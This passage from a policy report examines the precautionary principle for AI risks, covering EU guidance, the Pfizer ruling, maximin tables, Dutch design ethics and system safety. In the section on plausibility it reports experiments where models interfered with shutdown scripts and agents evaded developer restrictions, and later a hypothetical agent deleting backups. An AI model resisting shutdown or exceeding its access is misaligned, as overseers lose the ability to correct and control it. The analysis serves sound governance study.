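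| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that may be inconsistent with the EU's chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Choose a proportionate measure and review it |

The Rio Declaration commits governments only to not using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and a government could comply while doing very little. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists wrote at a conference in the United States, would stop many activities until someone had shown them to be safe. Two people who both support "the precautionary principle" for AI may therefore want very different laws.

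### The Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is still the main official guide. Officials first identify a possible harm and then commission a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and states how uncertain its results are. If the risk remains unclear, politicians decide whether it is acceptable. They may decide to do nothing, and if they act, their measure has to meet five conditions:

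- **Proportionality.** The measure should match the level of protection that society has chosen and should not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but often a milder one will do. Officials should also count harm that appears only after ten or twenty years, or that affects future generations.
- **Non-discrimination.** Comparable cases need the same treatment. The EU could not restrict an American company's model and spare a European one with the same abilities.
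- **Consistency.** The measure should resemble those already in force in similar fields where the science is complete.
- **Costs and benefits.** Officials compare the effects of acting with those of not acting. They include effects without a price, and give public health more weight than economic interests.
- **Review.** The measure stays in force while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept. Officials change it when research gives them reason to.

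Under the guidance, officials should also take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable, so a warning about AI doesn't need majority support. Precautions against AI risks can include funding research or informing the public, as well as prohibitions.

The Commission did not want to make companies prove in every case that their products are safe. Legislators had already imposed this burden for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale. They could do the same for the most capable AI models, but only by passing a law.

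Garnett and Parsons compared 15 EU laws, decisions and court judgments to see whether the institutions had followed this guidance. The legislation followed it inconsistently, and it was often unclear how much uncertainty or harm was enough to justify precaution. Judges were more consistent and generally required plausible evidence of a hazard.

### The Pfizer judgment

The leading judgment concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In 1998 the EU banned this use because bacteria in animals might become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, sued.

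The Court of First Instance upheld the ban on antibiotic additives on 11 September 2002 (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). According to the case comment *Precautionary Principle*, the judges held that officials do not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk" to act, but cannot rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that has not been scientifically verified.

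The EU had evidence for parts of the route by which virginiamycin in feed could harm patients. This was enough for it to act under the precautionary principle, even though it could not identify a patient who had been harmed. For loss of control over AI, anyone can now make at most a similarly partial case.

### Gardiner's version

The judges did not say how officials should choose once a danger meets the test. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed an answer based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

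Maximin can give up large benefits for a slightly better worst case, as the German Ethics Council noted in its biosecurity opinion. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option is worth 7 or 6 depending on events and the other 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the outcome worth 15 is 99% likely. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

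1. **Unknown odds.** Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. **Small gains.** The decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. **Unacceptable losses.** The options that maximin rejects could end in an outcome nobody should accept.
4. **Realistic outcomes.** The threats are credible.

House insurance is an everyday example of precaution. Few people know the odds that their house will burn down, but the premium matters little to them and losing the house would ruin them.

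#### A welfare-fraud algorithm

Suppose a welfare agency has software that picks out claimants for fraud investigations. The agency can use the software now or audit it first, and it will not use the software if the audit finds bias. In the table, positive numbers are benefits to society and negative numbers are losses, and all of them are invented. The audit, including the delay, counts as a loss of 4.

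| | Software is fair | Software is biased | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it now | 10 | −40 | −40 |
| Audit it first | 6 | −4 | −4 |

Maximin favours the audit, but the case does not meet Gardiner's condition that the odds be unknown. The agency can estimate the chance of bias by running the software on old cases, counting how often it wrongly flags people from each group, and comparing it with software that other agencies have audited. It can then calculate the expected value of each option. With these numbers, auditing first is better than using the software at once only if the chance of bias is above 10%.

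An official may still prefer the audit at 5%, because the losses would fall on poor families while the gains would go to taxpayers. That is a judgement about fairness rather than uncertainty. Once an agency knows that a type of software often discriminates, it does not need the precautionary principle to act. EU law has a separate principle of prevention for known harms.

#### A frontier model

A company has trained a model more capable than any before it. It can release the model now, test it first and release it if it passes, or withhold it. The tests may miss a problem, so the table needs a third column of outcomes. Testing lowers the payoff by 10, and a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as a safe release is good.

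| | People can control it | They can't, and tests reveal this | They can't, and tests miss this | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −100,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Test first | 90 | −10 | −100,010 | −100,010 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the company should withhold the model. If it refuses to consider that, maximin favours releasing the model untested, because in the worst case the tests fail to prevent a catastrophe and add a small cost. This is absurd, because the tests could avert disaster by revealing that the model is uncontrollable. Expected value gives a more sensible answer. Testing beats immediate release if there is more than a one in 10,000 chance that the model is uncontrollable and the tests would reveal it.

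But nobody knows whether the true chance is above or below that figure, and the choice between testing and withholding is even more sensitive to the probabilities. If most of the remaining probability is that the model is controllable, withholding becomes better than testing once the chance of an undetected failure exceeds about one in 1,100.

| Gardiner's condition | Welfare-fraud algorithm | Frontier model |
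|---|---|---|
| Unknown odds | Fails, because the agency can measure errors | Holds, because there are no past cases to count |
| Small gains | Holds for a short audit | Holds for a few months of testing, but not for withholding a model that could help cure diseases |
| Unacceptable losses | Holds for families who wrongly lose their income | Holds |
| Realistic outcomes | Holds | Disputed |

Neither case meets all four conditions. Maximin also needs an option that reliably avoids the worst outcome. Withholding a model does so only if no other company releases a similar one, which no single government or company can ensure.

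Steel makes a related criticism in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, arguing that Gardiner's conditions describe cases so easy that several rival rules would recommend the same choice. Most real decisions require relaxing those conditions, and Gardiner's version then gives little guidance on which rule to follow.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown odds from risk-avoidance, giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known, and argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for precaution. This view could cover both examples. The welfare agency may still audit software with a 5% chance of bias, and the company may test its model without first proving that the odds are unknowable. Both would still have to decide how much extra weight to give bad outcomes.

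### Whether precaution forbids everything

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that it forbids almost every option because almost every option carries a risk. If a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, it must also avoid regulations that carry such a risk. For example, delaying an AI model might postpone a medicine, and a welfare agency that switches off its software goes back to caseworkers who may be prejudiced themselves.

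Defenders reply that hardly anyone proposes such a strict rule. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This reply helps, but as Steel points out, it doesn't resolve cases in which the precaution itself could do severe harm. Requiring a minimum standard of evidence doesn't resolve them either, because the evidence of harm from the precaution may also meet that standard.

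His own solution divides proportionality into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also count against it. Efficiency requires people to choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

For AI, a government might adopt a version of the precautionary principle that requires it to prevent any action if there is scientific evidence that the action could kill millions of people. Testing a model before release passes the consistency requirement, since nobody has evidence that a few months of testing would kill millions. Bombing a rival country's data centre fails if that country has nuclear weapons, because the attack could start a war that kills millions. If testing and a ten-year ban offered equal protection, efficiency would favour testing.

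The welfare agency could use a version with a lower threshold of harm, which would require it to suspend any method of choosing suspects if there is evidence that the method discriminates. If studies show that the agency's caseworkers discriminate as well, it can't justify simply handing the work back to them. It could pick claimants at random until it has a fair method, and doing so would meet both requirements if random checks were cheap enough.

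The two versions have the same structure but different thresholds. This is the most convincing sense in which precaution can be a common rule. It lets a council explain why a small amount of evidence is enough for one measure and too little for another. But, like the principle of human dignity, it doesn't rank the two problems.

### Pascal's wager

The philosopher Neil Manson criticized versions of the precautionary principle that require no evidence. In 2002 he examined what he called the catastrophe principle, under which people should prevent any activity that could lead to catastrophe, however unlikely. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

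The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Manson objects to the catastrophe principle in the same way, since a precaution could also lead to catastrophe. A worldwide halt to AI might leave people without the one tool that could have stopped a later plague. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, it follows from the principle that we should both halt AI and not halt it.

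Manson's objection succeeds against the catastrophe principle, but most defenders of precaution already require more than a mere possibility of harm. Gardiner requires realistic outcomes, the European Commission requires reasonable grounds for concern, and the German judges in the Kalkar case let officials disregard dangers beyond the threshold of practical reason. Jonas's advice to give the worse forecast more weight needs a similar limit.

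Steel's consistency requirement leads to a similar conclusion. A version of the precautionary principle that requires less evidence covers more threats, but it is also easier to use against the precautions themselves. People who worry about AI catastrophe therefore have their own reason to want a real standard of evidence.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Sunstein also argued that weak versions of the principle, like the Rio Declaration, are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete proof before taking care, but the history of regulation suggests otherwise. In most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013), people had evidence of a danger but did not act on it in time. The first volume contained 14 case studies on hazards such as asbestos and the cattle disease BSE.

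In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee reviewed the 34 case studies in both volumes and found that only five described precautionary action. One of the five was the EU's ban on some antibiotics in animal feed, which Gee called belated. In several other cases, companies had defended their products by casting doubt on the science. Over two decades, the EU budgeted €28.5 billion for research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but spent only about 3% of it studying their possible hazards.

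Critics say the studies neglect the opposite mistake, needless regulation. They see the principle as a "blunt instrument with which to bludgeon new technologies to death", in the words of a commentary published by the Cambridge Network. For its first volume, the agency asked industry for examples of needless regulation but received none it considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had described as false alarms.

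They accepted four:

- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In most of the rest, the government had never regulated the supposed risk, critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or a measure had reduced one risk but increased another. The four false alarms mainly cost money, but the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths.

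These counts show that regulators often ignore good warnings and that many complaints about false alarms are wrong, but not that false alarms are rare. The agency chose most of its other case studies because they contained missed warnings, so nobody can compare the two totals as if they came from a random sample. Hansen and Tickner also set a demanding standard for false alarms, counting one only if a government had regulated the activity and scientists later had high confidence (at least 67%) that it did not pose the suspected risk.

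If a company tests an AI model for signs that it might escape control, finds none and releases it without incident, the tests may have been unnecessary, or the danger may not have appeared yet. Scientists could therefore rarely be confident enough to call the warning about losing control false. Suspected bias in a welfare program is easier to judge, because an auditor can establish within months whether the suspicion was right.

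The AI industry also differs from the industries in *Late lessons*. Makers of leaded petrol and tobacco denied that their products were dangerous, while the heads of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 warning about extinction. Some critics considered the warning a form of advertising. Regulators therefore cannot assume that companies will play down every kind of harm, or trust a company's warning just because it seems to go against the company's interest.

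### Hypothetical or plausible

Most of the remaining disagreement about precaution and AI catastrophe is over whether the danger is purely hypothetical or plausible on incomplete evidence. The *Pfizer* judgment rules out precautionary measures against a purely hypothetical danger, however terrible the outcome would be. If the danger is plausible, officials may act, but their measures must be proportionate.

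The ethicist David Resnik has suggested some signs that a threat is plausible: the account of it is coherent and precise, fits what scientists already know, and has precedents or close analogies. A plausible threat need not be probable. By these standards, AI-assisted biological weapons are a plausible threat. Past pandemics show the possible scale of harm, and past attacks show that some people have the motive, although in 2026 TAB found mixed evidence on how much AI would help an attacker.

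Loss of control over AI has no precedent on a catastrophic scale, so the case that it could happen depends on evidence about each step that would lead to it. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported experiments in which some models interfered with a script meant to shut them down, in some cases even when told to allow the shutdown. By 2026, AI agents had also got around their developers' restrictions outside such experiments.

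This evidence supports the early steps, where a system pursuing a task may treat a restriction or a shutdown as an obstacle. The shutdown experiments used contrived tasks, and the models may have resisted only because they gave too much weight to finishing them. The risk remains even then, because the operator still has a system that resists shutdown. Researchers have much less evidence for the later steps, in which a system would have to keep operating for a long time against determined opposition and do enormous damage.

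The evidence is similar in form to that in the antibiotics case, where scientists had also established parts of a route to harm without observing all of it. The AI evidence is weaker in one respect, because resistance to other antibiotics had already harmed patients. Still, a claim whose early steps have experimental support is no longer "mere conjecture". Disagreement among AI researchers does not change this. The European Commission cites a World Trade Organization ruling that opposing views among qualified scientists may indicate scientific uncertainty, which is what precaution is meant for.

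The evidence justifies mandatory testing, incident reporting and research into controlling AI, because the burden of these measures is small compared with the possible harm and governments can revise them as results come in. It does not by itself justify a permanent worldwide ban, which would be a far greater burden and might deprive people who are already ill of treatments. A temporary halt falls between these, and the case for one would be stronger if tests showed models becoming harder to control as they became more capable.

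### Where European bodies have used the principle for AI

The European Parliament applied precaution to robots in February 2017, in a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. Under a code of conduct in its annex, researchers should anticipate the effects of their work on safety and take precautions in proportion to the level of protection. Parliament also noted that AI might one day surpass human intellectual capacity, and called for research into long-term risks. But the code's clause on precaution covers the safety of robotics research in general and does not mention a loss of human control over society.

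National ethics councils have used the precautionary principle less directly. In its 2023 opinion on AI, the German Ethics Council appealed to ethical precaution when it called for plans against digital blackouts. Its discussion of discrimination relied on supervision, transparency and people's right to challenge decisions.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models contains the clearest use of the principle for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign its safety chapter recognise the importance of precaution when there is too little scientific data to assess a systemic risk fully. They also agree to consider where current development trends may lead, so they cannot consider only the harms that existing models have already caused.

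*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for an international obligation to regulate AI, partly on the basis of human rights law. Sunstein objects to precaution in general, but he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for worst cases to which nobody can assign probabilities. The paper concludes that this principle would justify regulating existential risk from AI without conclusive evidence. Sunstein's general objection is therefore compatible with precaution against this danger. According to Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (2024), philosophers who write about climate change increasingly defend similar principles for catastrophes alone.

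In these examples, European bodies and scholars invoke precaution for accidents, infrastructure failure and catastrophe, and rarely for discrimination. This is partly reasonable, because discrimination by software is well documented and the law already forbids much of it. But some present harms are as uncertain as loss of control. Nobody knows how far doctors will lose the ability to diagnose patients without AI, or how decades of automated sorting will affect the people it repeatedly misclassifies. The German Ethics Council recommended monitoring the loss of skills and studying the long-term effects of sorting. It did not present these as precautionary measures, but they would qualify under the Commission's guidance.

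## Dutch philosophy of technology: designing for values, control and disruption

As a precaution, a government can order tests of a dangerous AI system or delay its release, but engineers still have to decide what to build. Philosophers at the Dutch technical universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente work on that decision.

One of their standard examples is the Oosterschelde, a tidal estuary in the flood-prone province of Zeeland. The original plan was to close it off with a dam, but fishermen, water-sports enthusiasts and environmental groups objected that the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. Engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe storms. People had thought they must choose between safety and nature, but this design gave them most of both. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft, used the case in a 2020 lecture described in the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value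 hierarchy*.

This is one reason to teach ethics as part of engineering. Another is that a technology's effects depend on its design as well as its use, as van de Poel (2024) argues in *Design for values*. Engineers therefore make moral choices, and van de Poel (2015), in *Design for values in engineering*, found that they usually do so implicitly and unsystematically. The Rathenau Institute assesses technologies for the Dutch parliament, while these philosophers mostly address the people who build them. Their ideas also reach advisory bodies. Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft, for example, belonged to the European Group on Ethics when it published its 2018 statement on AI.

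### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is a method for building moral values into a technology while people are still designing it. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington in Seattle developed it from the 1980s on, at first for computer systems. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, describe its three kinds of investigation:

- **Conceptual:** Whom will the technology affect, which values are at stake, and what do those values mean here?
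- **Empirical:** What do the affected people need, think and experience?
- **Technical:** Which designs support these values, and do they work?

Designers go back and forth between the three. A prototype may reveal a conflict that nobody noticed in the interviews, and the team then has to rethink what it meant by a value.

"Privacy" is too vague for a programmer to implement, so van de Poel proposed a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In Aizenberg and van den Hoven's example, a team decides that privacy requires informed consent, and that informed consent requires the software to collect nothing until the user opts in. The team adopts each requirement for the sake of the level above, but neither follows by logical deduction, so critics can dispute the choice.

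They may also disagree about what the value means. If privacy is secrecy, a health app should collect as little data as possible and delete it soon. If privacy is control, the app needs a screen where patients decide who sees what. On a third view, data should go only where the setting makes it appropriate, so the app should show a diagnosis to a doctor but not to an employer.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, apply the method to an imaginary tax office that wants a neural network to pick out declarations for fraud checks. Their example fits the hierarchy like this:

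| Level | Tax-fraud software |
|---|---|
| Value | Freedom from bias |
| Norm | Do not systematically and unfairly disadvantage any person or group |
| Design requirements | Leave out ethnicity. Leave out postcodes and other data that can stand in for ethnicity. Train on representative cases. Optimise for fair selection as well as for finding fraud. |

The last requirement still has to be translated into a number that a programmer can test. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups file declarations, and that 100 people in group A and 50 in group B commit fraud. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly selects 10% of the honest people. These rates are equal, but someone selected from group B is more likely to be innocent, because the software selects 170 people in group A, of whom 80 (47%) are guilty, and 135 in group B, of whom 40 (30%) are guilty.

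The software can't equalise all three percentages if the fraud rates differ and it selects some honest people, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most. The hierarchy doesn't settle this, but it requires the team to write down its decision, so that a taxpayer or a judge can challenge it.

People who disagree about values may still reach what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, which closely resembles Stix and Maas's incompletely theorised agreements. Someone worried about unfair benefit decisions and someone worried about loss of control could both require that operators be able to suspend a system immediately. However, van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful participants and neglect marginalised people or future generations. Even a design team that interviews welfare claimants can't consult future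 generations.

In practice, mostly people concerned with present harms have used the method. Aizenberg and van den Hoven put human dignity at the top of their hierarchy, with freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life directly below it. A team could start from the right to life and work down to safeguards against mass-casualty misuse, but the topics Aizenberg and van den Hoven chose include discrimination, privacy and the loss of jobs. *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach* (2019) proposed the method for AI in general, in a journal issue on superintelligence, so the method does not exclude catastrophic risk.

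### When a system learns something its designers did not specify

The tax office could meet every requirement in the table and still get biased software. Umbrello and van de Poel explain that a neural network may come to behave as if it followed a biased rule, even though nobody wrote that rule and it can't be seen in any single variable. The bias is emergent because it comes from the training, and opaque because inspecting the network may not reveal it. Value sensitive design works best when designers can specify what a system will do, but with machine learning they specify the training and then find out what it produced.

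The harmful goals that worry safety researchers can arise in the same way, so the method fails at the same point for both concerns. A remedy for one could help with the other.

Umbrello and van de Poel proposed introducing a system gradually, monitoring it throughout its life and sometimes avoiding certain machine-learning techniques. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) judged the fear that AI might take over or eradicate humans unrealistic for the foreseeable future. He saw more reason to worry about systems that are not intelligent enough for their tasks. But he also argued that AI systems can drift from the values their designers gave them, and his solution is close to what people who fear a takeover want.

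Van de Poel proposed "meta-values", such as reversibility, transparency and accountability, which limit how a system may change. A system could, for instance, store earlier versions of itself so that its operators can go back to one that worked properly. Values such as fairness may need a new interpretation in each setting, but he wanted the meta-values built in so firmly that the system can't lose them.

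He rejected the alternative of giving machines their own moral reasoning, which some work in machine ethics aims to do. He argued that nobody knows how to build artificial moral intelligence and that the extra complexity could cause more unintended consequences.

The weak point of his proposal is the word "immutable". Engineers can put firm limits in the ordinary software around a neural network, such as a rule that blocks it from the internet, but they have no reliable way to put an unbreakable rule inside the network, where the original difficulty lies. Stored versions help only if operators notice the problem in time and control every running copy. Van de Poel also asked only that a system's development be reversible, because he considered it unrealistic to demand this of all its consequences. For example, if a tax office reinstalls last year's software, a family that had to sell its house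 still doesn't get it back.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats made "meaningful human control" a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons before anyone had said exactly what it meant. They feared a responsibility gap, in which a machine kills unlawfully and nobody can fairly be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied a definition, adapting a theory of when people control their own actions. It has two conditions:

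1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
2. **Tracing.** People can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. This person has to understand the system and endorse what it does.

The commander of a drone that selects its own targets may want to stop armed fighters but have strong moral reasons to spare anyone who surrenders. If the drone fires on a man who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, it fails the tracking condition. If nobody who designed or deployed the drone understood that it couldn't recognise a surrender, it also fails the tracing condition.

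Adding an operator who approves each strike within seconds wouldn't be enough. The army would have someone to blame, but this person would understand no more than the others did. But a ship's automatic gun that fires only at incoming missiles could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, if the officer who switches it on knows its limits.

A software agent is harder to judge. Suppose a manager tells one to cut the company's data-storage costs, and it deletes the backups. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses a distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, and more distant ones. The agent tracks the manager's proximal reason, to save money on storage, but not the more distant one, to keep the company running.

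The tracing condition is no easier to meet. The manager did not know how the agent works, the developer did not know the company, and the IT department approved the agent without realising that it could reach the backups. Each understood only part of the situation, and perhaps nobody understood enough of it to meet the condition. The paper concludes that agents make both conditions more demanding than was anticipated in the original theory.

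Control also depends on whose reasons count. If an agent only had to follow its user's wishes, one that helped a terrorist design a pathogen would be under perfect control. The 2026 paper reports an argument that the system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not only its user's. On this view, catastrophic misuse is a failure of control. But somebody must decide in advance which reasons an agent should respond to, and in practice that is often the company that trains it.

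Of the four Dutch tools, meaningful human control covers loss of control most directly. It also covers a caseworker who signs whatever a program recommends, because the decision no longer responds to the caseworker's reasons. Unlike the German Ethics Council's theory of action, it doesn't depend on whether machines have intentions. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's claim that untraceable systems lack meaningful human control "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be".

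The definition is less useful for checking whether a given system is under control. Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts or people's reasons were different, and testers can try only a few of the possible situations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that the theory is about clearly bounded systems such as a drone or a tank, and that it is unclear whether it allows for degrees of control. An AI agent that uses other companies' software and starts further agents has no clear boundary.

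### System safety and the childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. For years the tax authority pursued many of these parents for fraud they hadn't committed, and those who couldn't account for a small part of their costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and some cases ended in divorce or suicide. The Dutch data protection authority found that officials had used a risk classification system, and Dobbe writes that algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

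Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft, thinks the biased variable that an auditor might look for and remove explains too little. He applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who studies accidents in aviation and other fields that depend on software. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and rules, and accidents happen when nobody enforces the constraints that would keep that system out of dangerous states. One such constraint might have been that an official must hear a family's side before the family loses its income.

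Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) illustrates this with weather forecasts, which are often wrong but rarely cause plane crashes because pilots know how to adapt, and face recognition, which can work perfectly for someone who wants to persecute a minority.

A person or program that controls a process needs four things: a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to act, information about what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. Dobbe found serious failures in all four in the benefits affair. The same requirements apply to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it, a case that Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*.

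| What control requires | Childcare benefits | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A goal with safety constraints | No safeguard against condemning innocent families | Limits on the agent, but not always a named person who sets them |
| Power to act | Officials acted on unjustified suspicions | Staff can block or reverse changes, but perhaps too late |
| Information | Illegitimate data about families | Automatic monitoring, with people checking only some cases in depth |
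| A model of the process | No account of what an accusation does to a family | Reviewers judge single changes and may miss their combined effect |

Carlucci and colleagues say control is lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This can happen gradually, without any part breaking or the AI turning hostile. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents and found important responsibilities with no named owner. The companies may have assigned these internally, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

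A benefits scandal and a loss of control can therefore have similar causes, such as a missing safeguard, a late warning or a manager who doesn't know what the system is doing. These shared causes connect the two subjects more closely than a report with one chapter on each would. Researchers on both sides have also found this connection independently of any ethics council. Dobbe criticises the AI safety field for its narrow focus on models, but Carlucci and colleagues, who work on loss of control, also use Leveson's methods and cite a paper that Dobbe co-wrote. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes human extinction among the losses that such an analysis can start from.

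Leveson's approach conflicts with the tracing condition in one respect. She calls blame the enemy of safety, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Press coverage focused on the driver, but accident investigators also blamed Uber's weak supervision and poor safety culture. An organisation that meets the tracing condition by putting one person's name on every decision may only be choosing in advance who will take the blame for its own failures.

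A more serious objection is that the benefits affair resulted partly from policy. Politicians wanted a hard line on fraud, and officials enforced it. An engineer who takes an organisation's goals as given could help it pursue a harsh policy more efficiently. Dobbe replies that affected people must help decide which losses are unacceptable. He concedes that safety methods always impose or change power relations.

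For advanced AI, the main limit is again that a capable agent might get around its safeguards. Barrett and colleagues explicitly exclude alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, and regard it as an open question whether their framework would work for superintelligence.

Dobbe concludes, more radically, that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Safety requirements, like the Data Ethics Commission's risk levels, depend on a particular use. Where lives are at stake, he would often prefer simpler, specialised software. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but it doesn't protect its patients from a general-purpose model that somebody else builds. Carlucci and colleagues show a partial way around the problem. When a developer uses its own model to write code, the model has a definite use, and engineers can set constraints for that use.

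### Technologies that change moral concepts

These three tools start from values or losses that people can already name. Peter-Paul Verbeek, who developed his mediation theory at Twente, studies how technologies change the values themselves by shaping what people notice and feel responsible for. An ultrasound scan, for instance, lets parents see a fetus as a patient and can confront them with a decision they would not otherwise face. With Olya Kudina, Verbeek studied Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera. People near a wearer felt that it invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording, so privacy came to include a claim to the space around them as well as to their data. The theory is good for finding subtle present harms, including what the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra calls soft impacts. But it depends on people's experience with a technology, so it is little help in assessing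 a disaster that nobody has lived through.

Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a ten-year programme funded by the Dutch research council and led by Philip Brey of Twente, has extended this kind of research since 2020. The programme's page, *Co-creating Approaches to the Responsible Use of Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, defines disruptive technologies as those that radically alter everyday life, cultural practices and institutions, and may even challenge the concepts people use in moral thinking.

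The mechanical ventilator is an example of the last effect. It kept patients' hearts beating after their brains had stopped working for good, so doctors and legislators had to reconsider what "dead" means. In the programme's introductory book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2023), Hopster, Taebi and colleagues suggest that artificial wombs could lead people to reconsider "motherhood" in the same way, and that AI raises the question of what is unique to humans.

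The definition is broad, and *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* discusses technologies as different as deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control. An engineered pandemic would also disrupt society, but a researcher who ranks technologies by how much they unsettle institutions and concepts has no particular reason to put the deadliest first. Birth control, for example, changed people's ideas more than most weapons have, because it altered how they thought about sex and family.

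Members of the programme have nevertheless written about extreme risks from AI. Its publications include Van de Poel's 2023 chapter, in which he expressed doubts about a takeover and proposed ways to keep AI correctable. In the same year, Hopster and Maas published an article on disruptive AI, arguing that AI's effects might eventually match those of the industrial revolution and that it was implausible to assume no further progress. Matthijs Maas, who had also co-written the proposal for incompletely theorised agreements, was then affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The article therefore brought together people from both camps, although it treats AI more as a cause of social and legal change than as a threat to survival.

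Research on how concepts change could be most useful if people lose control of AI gradually rather than in a sudden takeover. Ministers might come to follow an AI system's advice on everything, and voters might slowly get used to calling this self-government. Surveys might show that most people feel in control, but a philosopher who studies conceptual change could point out that "self-government" no longer means what it did.

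It is much harder to say whether people have lost something or merely changed their minds, as they did about the definition of death. That judgement needs a standard that doesn't shift with public opinion. One candidate is Van de Poel's reversibility. To apply it, we would ask whether the government could still run the country without the system if voters decided to ignore the system's advice.

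## Nordic technology boards and the use of citizen panels

The Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish state set up in 1986, developed a procedure in which ordinary citizens choose the questions, whereas Dutch designers choose the questions themselves when they interview the people a technology will affect. Nordic organisations have since consulted citizens about AI in other ways, which have given participants less control over the agenda.

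### The consensus conference

The Danes adapted an American procedure from 1977 in which experts assessed medical technologies, according to Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*. In the Danish version laypeople make the judgement and experts serve as witnesses. It has five steps:

1. **Planning.** The organisers set the topic and appoint a committee that is responsible for a fair and open process.
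2. **Selection.** They recruit a panel of 12 to 16 people who have no special knowledge of the topic.
3. **Preparation.** The panel meets for two weekends with a facilitator. Members read an information pack, decide what the key points are, write their questions and choose the witnesses.
4. **Questioning.** At a public conference, the panel questions experts, interest groups and policymakers.
5. **Report.** The citizens write the conclusions themselves. *The Danish Consensus Conference* stresses that these do not come from a majority vote or from negotiation.

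In March 1999, for example, 14 citizens met for four days to discuss the regulation and ethics of genetically modified food, according to Participedia.

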